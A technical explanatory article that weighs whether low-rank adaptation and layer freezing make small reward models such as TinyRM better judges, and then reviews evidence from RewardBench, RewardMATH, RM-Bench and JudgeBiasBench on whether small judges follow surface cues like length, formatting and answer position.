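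$$W' = m\,\frac{W_0+BA}{\lVert W_0+BA\rVert_c}$$

The denominator contains the length of each column of $W_0+BA$, and $m$ is a trained list with one length per column. At the start, $m$ contains the column lengths of $W_0$, so $W'$ equals $W_0$.

A column with the entries (3, 4) has length 5. If $BA$ adds (1, −1), the sum is (4, 3), which also has length 5. If training also raises this column's entry in $m$ from 5 to 6, the final column is (4.8, 3.6). If $BA$ had added (3, 4) instead, the sum would point in the original direction, and dividing by its length would cancel the change. The low-rank part can therefore only change a column's direction, while $m$ sets its length. As with LoRA, the developer can merge the result into one ordinary matrix before use.

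Layer freezing adds no weights to the model. Pan argues that the lower layers hold general representations of language that are worth keeping. Frozen layers still process every input, so freezing reduces the resources needed for training but doesn't make the finished judge any faster.

### How many weights TinyRM trained

Pan used DoRA at rank 128. The attention matrices in ModernBERT-large, TinyRM's 400-million-parameter base, are 1,024 numbers wide. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, DoRA at this rank trains 263,168 numbers (131,072 each in $A$ and $B$, and 1,024 in $m$), about a quarter of the matrix's 1,048,576 entries.

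TinyRM trains a larger share of its weights than the original LoRA experiments did. Hu and colleagues trained as little as 0.01% of the weights of GPT-3, and 0.8 million of the 355 million in RoBERTa-large, an encoder close to TinyRM's size. The difference comes partly from TinyRM's high rank and partly from its narrow matrices. LoRA trains a share of $2r/d$ of a square matrix, where $r$ is the rank and $d$ is the matrix's width. At rank 128, that share is 6% for a matrix 4,096 wide, which is typical of a 7-billion-parameter model, and 25% for one 1,024 wide.

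LoRA also saves less computation when the model is small. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that training an $N$ by $N$ matrix takes $3N^2$ multiplications per token with full fine-tuning and $2N^2+6Nr$ with LoRA, where $r$ is the rank. LoRA therefore saves almost a third of the computation when $r$ is much smaller than $N$, but only 8% when $N=1{,}024$ and $r=128$.

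Freezing layers reduces the number of trained weights even more than DoRA does. A layer of ModernBERT-large has about 12.3 million weights in its attention and feed-forward matrices, and rank-128 adapters on all of these matrices would have about 2.3 million. Pan does not say which matrices DoRA covered. If it covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices in the unfrozen layers, the large TinyRM models had roughly the following numbers of trained weights, excluding the embeddings and the output layer.

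| Large TinyRM model | Layers trained, of 28 | Method | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat specialist | 2 | Full fine-tuning | 25 million |
| Reasoning specialist | 16 | DoRA | 37 million |
| Safety specialist | 21 | Full fine-tuning | 257 million |
| Generalist | 23 | Full fine-tuning | 282 million |

By this estimate, the chat specialist had fewer trained weights than the reasoning specialist, although only the reasoning specialist used a method known for training few. The chat specialist was also the weakest of the three large specialists on its own slice. The safety specialist had about ten times as many trained weights as the chat specialist and did well. The models differ in many other ways, but these results show no sign that training fewer weights produces better judges.

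### Why adaptation cannot add capacity

A merged LoRA or DoRA model is an ordinary network with the original number of layers, the original width and the original number of weights. Full fine-tuning could in principle arrive at those same weights, because it can set every entry to any value. If $L$ is any measure of a judge's error, including its error on unseen pairs, then

$$\min_{W} L(W) \;\le\; \min_{A,B} L\!\left(W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)$$

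The best judge that full fine-tuning could reach is at least as good as the best one that LoRA, DoRA or layer freezing could reach. Layer freezing, for example, is full fine-tuning with some of the changes fixed at zero. Hu and colleagues write that as LoRA's rank rises towards that of the original matrices, it can express roughly the same range of models as full fine-tuning.

The inequality compares the best possible weights, which training rarely finds. TinyRM's reasoning specialists trained for only about 213 steps, and after so few steps a restricted method may well reach better weights than an unrestricted one. Adaptation can still help by preserving knowledge from pretraining that full fine-tuning would overwrite, keeping the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data, or making good weights easier to find.

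One could reply that capacity matters in practice only as far as training can use it. If DoRA lets a small model use more of its capacity, the developer gets a better small judge, whatever the theory says. That is fair, but developers can apply DoRA to large models too. Adaptation makes up for small size only if it helps small models more than large ones. If $a$ stands for accuracy, the quantity that matters is

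$$\left(a_{\text{small, adapted}}-a_{\text{small, full}}\right)-\left(a_{\text{large, adapted}}-a_{\text{large, full}}\right)$$

and it has to be positive.

Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two encoders, using eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. On the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa-base, LoRA averaged 87.2 and full fine-tuning 86.4. On the 355-million-parameter version, the averages were 89.0 and 88.9. LoRA's larger advantage on the smaller model came entirely from one task, RTE. Without it, the smaller model averaged 87.3 with LoRA and 87.4 with full fine-tuning. Even with RTE included, the smaller model with LoRA scored 1.7 points below the larger one with full fine-tuning.

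TinyRM's results are similar. Its two reasoning specialists both used DoRA at the same rank, but the 150-million-parameter one still scored about 8 points lower than the larger one. DoRA did not close the gap, though it may have narrowed it, since there is no fully fine-tuned pair to compare them with.

### Low-rank against full fine-tuning

Early work on larger models found that LoRA often learned less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on code and mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. After training on about 100,000 programming questions, LoRA models solved 35.8% of test problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, compared with 49.7% for full fine-tuning. In mathematics, rank 64 was enough to come within 2 points of full fine-tuning. The gap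 was larger when the training data were billions of tokens of raw text. With mathematical text of this kind, LoRA at rank 256 peaked at 20.3% on grade-school problems, while full fine-tuning peaked at 29.3%.

A natural explanation is that the data contain more than an adapter can store. Thinking Machines tested this with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples, as long as the adapters covered all the layers and the dataset was not too large for them. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with the same number of trained weights. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, so using the same rate for both puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

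DoRA's reported advantage over LoRA may have a similar origin. Liu and colleagues found that DoRA scored 3.7 points higher than LoRA on commonsense questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and 1.0 point higher with a 13-billion-parameter one. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 had used a fixed learning rate. They then tuned LoRA and nine variants, including DoRA, over a wide range of rates. On the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, trained for mathematics at rank 128, the best results of all ten methods fell within 0.84 points of each other. Pan also used rank 128, and TinyRM is not much smaller than this Qwen3 model, although Qwen3 is a decoder and wrote out solutions instead of judging them. If the result carries over, ordinary LoRA would have worked about as well as DoRA for TinyRM.

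The closest controlled test of a small judge concerns safety. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. They used an encoder and a decoder from the Ettin family, which share their pretraining data, tokenizer, depth and width. They trained each model on 29,095 prompts, using either full fine-tuning or rank-16 LoRA on every attention and feed-forward matrix. LoRA trained 8.1 million adapter weights, equal to 2% of the model. They ran most configurations with 15 random seeds.

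When the models trained on labels alone at learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning beat training fewer weights by 2 to 3 percentage points on both the encoder and the decoder. The researchers then used the same search to choose each method's learning rate on the encoder, and the gap closed to within a margin they had set before the runs. They did not repeat the search for the decoder. At least for the encoder, then, the difference came from the learning rate rather than the method.

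In this experiment, changing the training target affected accuracy more than changing how many weights were trained. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points when the decoder trained with LoRA learned to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict. Because the reason comes after the verdict, the model cannot use it to reach the verdict, so any benefit must come through training. A content-free sentence of the same length did not help, which suggests the gain came from the information in the reasons.

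Classifying a single prompt is simpler than comparing two answers, so the result may not transfer to reward models. In two studies of models that generate answers, training fewer weights showed no consistent advantage. *AdaMame* (2026) reports 60.6% accuracy for LoRA and 59.2% for full fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), full fine-tuning of the policy scored 0.330 and LoRA 0.295 under the best reward signal, but under another they nearly tied, at 0.296 and 0.295.

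### What could explain DoRA's gain in TinyRM

Pan gives no figures for DoRA's gain over full fine-tuning on reasoning and leaves separate tests of each technique to future work. Comparing the specialists with one another can't isolate DoRA's effect either. The reasoning and chat specialists, for example, differed in their use of DoRA but also in frozen layers, data, instructions and learning rates, and they were scored on different tests.

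The size of the adapter is unlikely to matter much here. TinyRM's loss depends on one hidden token per pair, and a label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit, so the 54,600 reasoning pairs supply at most 54,600 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter on the same 16 layers, with about 290,000 weights, could store about 580,000 bits at Thinking Machines' rule of thumb of 2 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines makes this argument for reinforcement learning, where each attempt yields about one bit of feedback and LoRA matched full fine-tuning at rank 1. Pan's rank-128 adapters had far more capacity than the labels needed, so the low rank should have reduced accuracy very little, but this doesn't explain why accuracy would improve.

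Overfitting is a possible explanation, since a network of 400 million weights could memorise all the labels many times over. But Pan's models saw each pair only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise it. A model can still learn a misleading pattern found throughout the dataset, such as a preference for long answers, but a rank-128 adapter has plenty of capacity to learn that too.

There is more direct evidence that training fewer weights better preserves pretrained knowledge. Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming questions, then tested them on commonsense and science questions. The models averaged 41.4% after full fine-tuning and 50.9% after LoRA at rank 64. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency in RoBERTa-base, an encoder about the size of the smaller TinyRM. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy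 on six classification tasks, but the LoRA models remained better at predicting the kind of text used in pretraining.

Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning depends on the settings. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that some choices of $\alpha$ and learning rate made it forget more. They traced much of LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weight matrices that are almost unrelated to the existing ones. Shrinking these directions after training restored much of the model's grasp of ordinary text with little loss on the new task. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model trained on mathematics with LoRA lost about 5.5 points on its earlier abilities by the twelfth pass through the data. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) found that LoRA preserved more of an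 image-and-text model's general abilities than full fine-tuning did at the same learning rate. Using the same rate favours LoRA on this measure, because LoRA usually needs a higher rate to learn as much.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to TinyRM. Forgetting tends to increase with longer training, and 213 updates is a short run. Preserved knowledge also has to be useful for the verdicts. In Alderete and colleagues' study, every trained 400-million-parameter model, whether it used LoRA or full fine-tuning, flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. An 8-billion-parameter model that only received instructions flagged 2% to 3%. Any knowledge LoRA preserved in the small models did not prevent these errors.

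Easier optimization or luck in the search over settings could also explain DoRA's win. Pan's large reasoning specialist, which used DoRA, trained at a learning rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, lower than any of the fully fine-tuned large models. Thinking Machines would predict a rate about ten times higher for an adapter than for full fine-tuning, though the comparison is rough because $\alpha$ also scales the updates and Pan does not give its value. Pan also used batches of 256 pairs, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA sometimes copes less well with large batches. If anything, these conditions should have put DoRA at a disadvantage. The search probably found a good setting for DoRA and no equally good one for full fine-tuning. Preservation could also have contributed, and the published results are not enough to separate the two explanations.

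A controlled comparison would use the same base model, training pairs and instruction to test full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, each at several freezing depths. Each combination would need its own learning-rate search, with the same number of trials, scored on pairs from outside RewardBench. Each would also need several final runs. Alderete and colleagues cite simulations in which comparing two methods with one run each missed three out of four real improvements and declared a false one about one time in ten. Three methods, three freezing depths, two sizes and five seeds make 90 final runs, which is feasible when each takes about 213 updates on a model this small. Repeating a few of the combinations on a model of several billion parameters would show whether the small models gain more than the large one.

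### Small trained heads on large frozen models

A judge can have very few trained weights and still be large. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, built such judges from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first used LoRA to turn each model into a scalar reward model, with the Bradley-Terry loss on 95,017 preference pairs. They then froze each model and trained five linear probes on its internal states. A linear probe multiplies each number in those states by a trained weight and adds the results.

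For each answer, ProbeRM takes two lists of numbers from each of six layers: the state at the end of the answer and the average over the answer's tokens. In the 4-billion-parameter model each list has 2,560 numbers, so the full set, $z$, has 12 × 2,560 = 30,720. Each probe turns them into a score between 1 and 5,

$$s_k = 1 + \frac{4}{1+e^{-(w_k\cdot z+b_k)}}$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the trained weights of probe $k$. The five scores cover accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. Their mean is the reward. The probes learned from scores that two larger language models gave to 18,800 answers.

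The probes have 153,605 weights in total on the smaller model and 245,765 on the larger. The table gives average accuracy over RewardBench 2, JudgeBench, RM-Bench and a set of 1,000 pairs from educational applications.

| Version | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on the LoRA-adapted model | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| Probes on the original model | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| LoRA-adapted model without probes | 61.3 | 62.5 |

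In the middle row, only the probes are trained. On the 4-billion-parameter model, that is about one trained weight for every 26,000 in the network, and roughly 240 times fewer trained weights than the estimate for TinyRM's reasoning specialist. This version still outperforms the LoRA-adapted reward model without probes. The result supports a version of Pan's idea, since the original model's internal states already contain much of the information needed for a good verdict, and a simple readout trained on informative scores can extract it. But producing those states requires running all 4 billion parameters on every answer. ArmoRM, the 8-billion-parameter model whose rankings TinyRM learned from, also uses linear readouts on a frozen model.

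In the same table, the 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA scores 66.0, the same as the 8-billion-parameter model without it. But LoRA improves the larger model slightly more (by 2.1 points, compared with 1.3), so the gap between the two sizes grows when both use it. The differences are small, and Wang and colleagues report only one figure for each version. That is too little evidence to conclude that larger models gain more from LoRA, but nothing here suggests that smaller ones do.

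Wang and colleagues did not test a model below one billion parameters. The same probes on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose internal states each contain 1,024 numbers, would have 61,445 trained weights. Comparing that version with the two larger ones would show more directly how much usable information about answer quality a small model's states contain.

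## Whether small judges follow content or surface cues

A judge can pick the right answer without checking it if some visible feature, such as length, formatting, tone or position, correlates with right answers. Small judges might depend on such cues more than large ones, since measuring an answer's length takes less computation than following its argument.

The evidence only partly supports the worry that small judges follow surface cues rather than content. RewardBench's mathematics pairs contain a strong style cue, and many reward models score above 90% on them but do badly on tests that remove it. However, when researchers trained scalar judges of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to resist a list of known cues, the small ones resisted them about as well as the large ones, though they were less accurate. Small generative judges remained easier to mislead.

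### How RewardBench's reasoning pairs were built

Lambert and colleagues assembled the reasoning slice from two existing datasets. The 447 mathematics pairs set a human-written reference solution against a wrong solution from a fine-tuned GPT-4. The 984 programming pairs set a working program against a buggy one, with 164 pairs in each of six languages. The researchers gave mathematics extra weight so that both subjects count equally:

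$$a_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_{\text{math}} + a_{\text{code}}\right)$$

One mathematics pair therefore counts as much as 2.2 programming pairs. A judge that used style to get every mathematics pair right and guessed on the programming pairs would score 75%. TinyRM scored 91.2%, so even with a perfect mathematics score it must have got at least 82% of the programming pairs right. A cue in the mathematics pairs therefore cannot explain all of TinyRM's score.

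In the mathematics pairs, the surface cue is the number of steps. People writing solutions often skip steps that a language model writes out, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that the correct solutions have consistently fewer steps than the incorrect ones. A judge could get most of these pairs right by choosing the solution with fewer steps, without checking the mathematics. A judge that preferred longer answers would get most of them wrong, which may be why OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model did far worse than chance on them.

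The programming pairs are a better test in this respect because the buggy programs are altered copies of the working ones, so length and layout offer few clues. But a judge may not need to trace what the program does, since many bugs make a line look unusual and a model trained to predict tokens could simply prefer the more ordinary version. The six languages also share the same 164 problems, so the pairs are not independent. For a judge that scores 91% on the whole slice, the 95% margin is 1.6 points if every pair is independent, and 2.5 points if the judge always gets all six versions of a problem right or all six wrong.

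### RewardMATH

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RewardMATH, a replacement for the mathematics pairs. It has 483 problems, each with one correct solution and nine wrong ones. The wrong solutions came from 14 language models. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions, so they look more like the wrong ones. A judge succeeds only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, which guessing achieves 10% of the time.

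*AceMath* (2024), which introduced a family of mathematical language models and reward models, compares results on the two tests:

| Judge | Parameters | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 72.5 | 26.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 7 billion | 94.4 | 17.2 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward | 8 billion | 96.9 | 22.2 |
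| InternLM2 reward | 20 billion | 95.1 | 34.0 |
| InternLM2 reward | 7 billion | 94.9 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-o1 process reward model | 7 billion | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| AceMath reward model | 7 billion | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math reward model | 72 billion | 96.0 | 68.5 |
| AceMath reward model | 72 billion | 97.1 | 68.9 |

Part of the drop comes from the stricter format. If a judge ranks the correct solution above each wrong one with probability $p$, and the nine comparisons are independent, it ranks the correct solution above all nine with probability $p^9$, so 95% accuracy per comparison becomes 63%. ArmoRM's 98.7% would become 89%, but it scored 20.5%, so the format cannot explain most of its drop.

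ArmoRM probably won no more than 84% of the individual comparisons, since 0.84 to the ninth power is about 0.205. The true figure is likely lower, because all nine comparisons involve the same correct solution and tend to succeed or fail together. TinyRM's reasoning specialist learned from ArmoRM's rankings, so it may share some of that model's reliance on cues.

The Skywork-o1 model, which scores the steps of a solution, ranks lowest of the trained reward models on the old pairs but outperforms several of them by a wide margin on the new ones. *AceMath* suggests that the old test disadvantaged it because human-written solutions lack the reasoning steps typical of model-written ones.

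The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* includes a much smaller judge, OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model. It ranked near the top on RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it scored below the 7-billion-parameter model that ranked last on RewardBench. In best-of-N sampling, its choices soon stopped improving and got worse as the selection became stricter, a failure known as overoptimization.

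When RewardMATH appeared in October 2024, most reward models scored around 30% or less on it. But by December, the 7-billion-parameter AceMath model had reached 57.8%, and the 72-billion-parameter version had scored 11 points higher, at 68.9%. The smaller AceMath model scored 37 points above ArmoRM, which is about the same size, so training and base model must account for most of that gap.

RewardMATH is still in use. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) uses it to test how well models judge mathematical solutions directly.

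### Small judges on harder mathematics

*AceMath* also trained reward models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the general-purpose Qwen2.5 family, and tracked their accuracy as the amount of data grew. In the main tests, a reward model picks one of eight solutions and is scored on the share of its picks that are correct. Models wrote all the solutions, so the reward model can't rely on differences between human and machine style.

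On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, models of every size improved steadily with more data. On three harder sets that require more advanced knowledge, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters barely improved, while those with 14 and 32 billion gained more. This is some of the better evidence that small judges lack something that more preference data does not supply. It fits both the knowledge and depth hypotheses, because the harder problems require more facts and probably longer derivations. The comparison covers one model family and one pass through the data, so a different training setup might help the small models more.

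Scores on the old pairs were also a poor guide to usefulness. *AceMath* compared reward models with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the eight solutions and needs no judge. Majority voting averaged 65.0% over seven sets of problems, while an updated version of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged only 62.3%. The 7-billion-parameter AceMath model averaged 67.4%, and a perfect judge would have reached 77.2%.

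A judge can also ignore style and still not check whether a solution answers the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested how reward models choose among several solutions when the input is altered. Removing the question reduced the quality of their choices only slightly, while pairing the solutions with the wrong questions reduced it much more. The paper concludes that these models mostly assess whether the reasoning is coherent. Coherence is more than a surface cue, since incoherent derivations are usually wrong, but a judge that relies on it could easily accept a careful solution to a misread problem.

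### Style against substance in RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests the influence of style directly. Liu and colleagues collected 1,327 prompts, of which 529 concern mathematics, 441 safety, 228 code and 129 chat. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong answer to each prompt. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers. They then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points.

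Each of the three right versions meets each of the three wrong ones, which gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Right: detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Right: detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

In the easy condition, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In the normal condition, the styles match, and in the hard condition, the wrong answer is more elaborate. In chat, concise right answers average 40 tokens and formatted wrong answers average 489. In mathematics, the averages are 319 and 720.

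The Schrödinger's cat pair shows how style can outweigh a factual error. The reward model scored the correct sentence at 4.48, only 0.01 above the wrong one. Liu and colleagues then extended the wrong sentence with the phrase "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics". Those seven words of padding raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the correct answer is better falls to

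$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4.48-4.66)}} = 45.5\%$$

so the judge now picks the wrong one.

A judge that followed only style would score 100% in the easy condition, 50% in the normal one and 0% in the hard one. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing. A judge that ignored style would score the same in all three conditions. Real judges fall in between, and a simple model gives a rough idea of where. Suppose that the gap between the right and wrong answers' scores varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve. Correctness moves the center of the curve up by $c$, and a more elaborate style moves it up or down by $s$, both measured in standard deviations. Then

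$$a_{\text{easy}} = \Phi(c+s), \qquad a_{\text{hard}} = \Phi(c-s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The last two columns below apply this model to published scores from 2024.

| Judge | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard | Pull of correctness, c | Pull of style, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 8 billion | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
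| BTRM | 7 billion | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| SOLAR Instruct | 10.7 billion | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| Tulu 2.5 (preference mix) | 70 billion | 72.8 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Nemotron reward | 340 billion | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average of the judges that Liu and colleagues tested, but style influenced it slightly more than correctness did. SOLAR instead preferred plainer answers. The 340-billion-parameter model relied on style less than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the table, but was still barely above chance in the hard condition. These judges differ in data and base model, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. The smallest model in the study had 2 billion parameters.

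Results also depended heavily on the subject. In the hard condition, the Skywork model scored 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, well below chance. On safety, it averaged 95.7% across all conditions. The Nemotron model gives each answer a separate correctness score. Liu and colleagues found that right and wrong answers received clearly different scores on safety, but their scores overlapped heavily on mathematics and code.

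A refusal looks very different from a harmful answer, whatever the formatting. The judge still has to recognize whether the prompt calls for a refusal, but it doesn't have to find a small error in a long text. A small judge could therefore score high on safety even if it reads content poorly, and high scores are plausibly easier to get on safety than on reasoning.

Performance in the hard condition also appears to matter for training. Liu and colleagues studied four reward models and the policies trained with them, and found that policies depended less on style when the reward model had scored better in the hard condition. Across mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between reward-model scores and policy performance was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few models, and the RM-Bench correlation has a p-value of 0.07.

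### Measuring cue by cue

JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tests cues one at a time. It starts from pairs of answers with human preference labels and introduces 12 kinds of cue. Seven concern style: length, attractive formatting, citations, confident wording, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. For these, a language model removed the cue from the better answer and added it to the worse one. To test confident wording, for example, the better answer might state that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the worse one that 0.11 is "undoubtedly" greater. Two others add a statement about the writer's gender or race to the better answer. The remaining three are the order of the answers, a claim that most people prefer the worse one, and a phrase suggesting that the second answer is a considered revision of the first.

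The researchers used a second language model to discard rewritten pairs in which the better answer might have changed. Human reviewers checked a sample of the rewritten pairs and judged that 97% kept the original order of quality. The final test has 4,504 pairs. Scalar judges score one answer at a time, so only nine cues, covering 3,004 pairs, apply to them.

The measure of bias is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR):

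$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly without the cue but wrongly with it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly without the cue}}$$

Leaving out pairs that the judge already got wrong helps separate susceptibility to cues from ordinary mistakes, so a judge's accuracy doesn't determine its BSR. Two scalar judges built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models were both about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but one had a BSR of 11.4% and the other 23.3%. The judge with the lower BSR is from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Its 8-billion-parameter predecessor from the first Skywork series had a BSR of 20.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more and better preference data.

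BSR also counts random changes in verdict. A judge that guessed afresh each time would have a BSR of 50% without favoring any cue. Counting the wrong verdicts that become correct helps show how much of the change is random. For the general-purpose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adding cues turned 384 correct verdicts wrong and 291 wrong verdicts correct. The net loss was 93 pairs, or 2 points of accuracy, but its BSR of 10.2% makes the effect look much larger. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the corresponding counts were 1,087 and 118, which indicates that the cues strongly influenced its verdicts. Random changes could also distort comparisons between sizes, since a small judge may score more pairs almost equally, and any change to the text can reverse those verdicts.

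### The size series

Zhou and colleagues trained scalar and generative judges from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using the same procedure at every size for each type. For both types, accuracy rose with size on the original pairs and on the pairs with cues. Scores on RewardBench, JudgeBench, RMB and RM-Bench also rose steadily.

BSR, the measure of bias, fell noticeably as generative judges increased in size, but stayed low in scalar judges of every size, with only small fluctuations. At 7 billion parameters, the rates were 10.8% for the generative judge and 12.2% for the scalar one.

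When a known surface cue appeared, a scalar judge with 0.5 billion parameters kept its correct verdicts about as reliably as one with 14 billion. This is evidence against the idea that small scalar judges are bound to rely on surface cues. Small size mainly weakened the judge's ability to tell which answer was better, so it started with fewer correct verdicts.

Only the generative judges became less biased with size, for several possible reasons. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger generative judges focus more on an answer's substance, and that training scalar judges on differences between scores makes them stable at any size. The generative judges also faced three cues that don't apply to scalar ones, including answer order. They had to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which very small models may do less consistently. Since BSR includes noise, part of the improvement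 could come from steadier verdicts.

### What bias-aware training changes

Every judge in the size series received bias-aware training, so the results show what small judges can learn, and not how ordinary small reward models behave. Zhou and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to contain a cue such as confident wording or attractive formatting, and added these versions to the training data. The scalar judge learned to score the chosen answer above both the original rejected answer and the rewritten one. In its usual form, the loss is

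$$\text{loss} = -\log\frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}+e^{r_{\text{rejected}}}+e^{r_{\text{rewritten}}}}$$

If a judge scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4, the loss is 0.37. Adding a rewritten answer that scores 1.0 because of its confident tone raises the loss to 0.82. Training then pushes down the rewritten answer's score almost twice as strongly as the original rejected answer's, because the rewritten answer's score is closer to the chosen answer's.

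Generative judges first learned from reasoning written by GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for correct verdicts and for keeping to the required format.

The table shows the effect at 7 billion parameters. The last three columns are general benchmarks. The generative judges had to be right in both orders on these benchmarks, so their scores there can't be compared with the scalar judges' scores.

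| Judge and training | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| Scalar, bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.3 |
| Generative, ordinary data | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| Generative, bias-aware | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

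The ordinary scalar judge scored 89.9% on RewardBench, but 33.3% of its correct verdicts changed when a cue favored the wrong answer (BSR). Most of the reduction in BSR came from the new data. Adding the data without changing the loss reduced BSR to 14.4%, while changing the loss alone reduced it only to 30.4%.

Too much bias-aware training also lowers benchmark scores. With one rewritten pair for every four original pairs, the generative judge scored 79.7% on RewardBench and 60.7% on RMB. With equal numbers of rewritten and original pairs, it scored 75.2% and 53.2%, and its BSR was no better.

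Both bias-aware judges were more accurate with the cues than without them. If they had learned to ignore the cues, their accuracy should have stayed about the same. The scalar judge's figures imply that roughly 58% of its originally wrong verdicts became right when the cue was added, compared with about 24% after ordinary training. It may have learned to treat confident wording or heavy formatting as a sign of a bad answer, which would still be relying on surface cues.

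JudgeBiasBench always puts its style cues on the worse answer, so a judge that had overcorrected and now preferred answers without those cues would score very well. Separate scores for RM-Bench's easy and hard conditions would help reveal this. A judge that had learned to ignore style would improve in the hard condition without falling below its normal accuracy in the easy one, while an overcorrected judge would do worst when the better answer was more elaborate. The slight rise in the scalar judge's RM-Bench average suggests that any overcorrection did no net harm there, but gains in one condition could hide losses in another.

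This uncertainty matters especially for small judges. Penalizing seven known features is much simpler than assessing an answer's content, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model could well manage the first without the second. Low BSR at that size is good evidence that the training worked against the listed cues, but weaker evidence that it works against new ones, because the training and the test covered the same kinds of cue.

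### Position bias

For judges that see both answers together, position can be one of the strongest cues. Zhou and colleagues placed the better answer first in 500 pairs and then swapped the order. The general-purpose Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters judged 86.4% of the pairs correctly in the first order. After the swap, 45.8% of those correct verdicts became wrong, which puts its accuracy in the second order between 47% and 60%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed only 9.6% of its correct verdicts.

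Smaller judges can be more lopsided, and in the other direction. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that judges with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters chose the answer in second position about 80% of the time. This puts a limit on their accuracy. Suppose that a judge sees every pair in both orders, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be its accuracy when the better answer comes first and second. It chooses the second position whenever it is right about a better answer placed second or wrong about one placed first, so

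$$\frac{a_2 + (1-a_1)}{2} = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_2 - a_1 = 0.6$$

Since $a_2$ cannot exceed 100%, $a_1$ cannot exceed 40%. The judge's average accuracy is then at most 70%, and the judge would score at most 40% under JudgeBench's both-orders rule.

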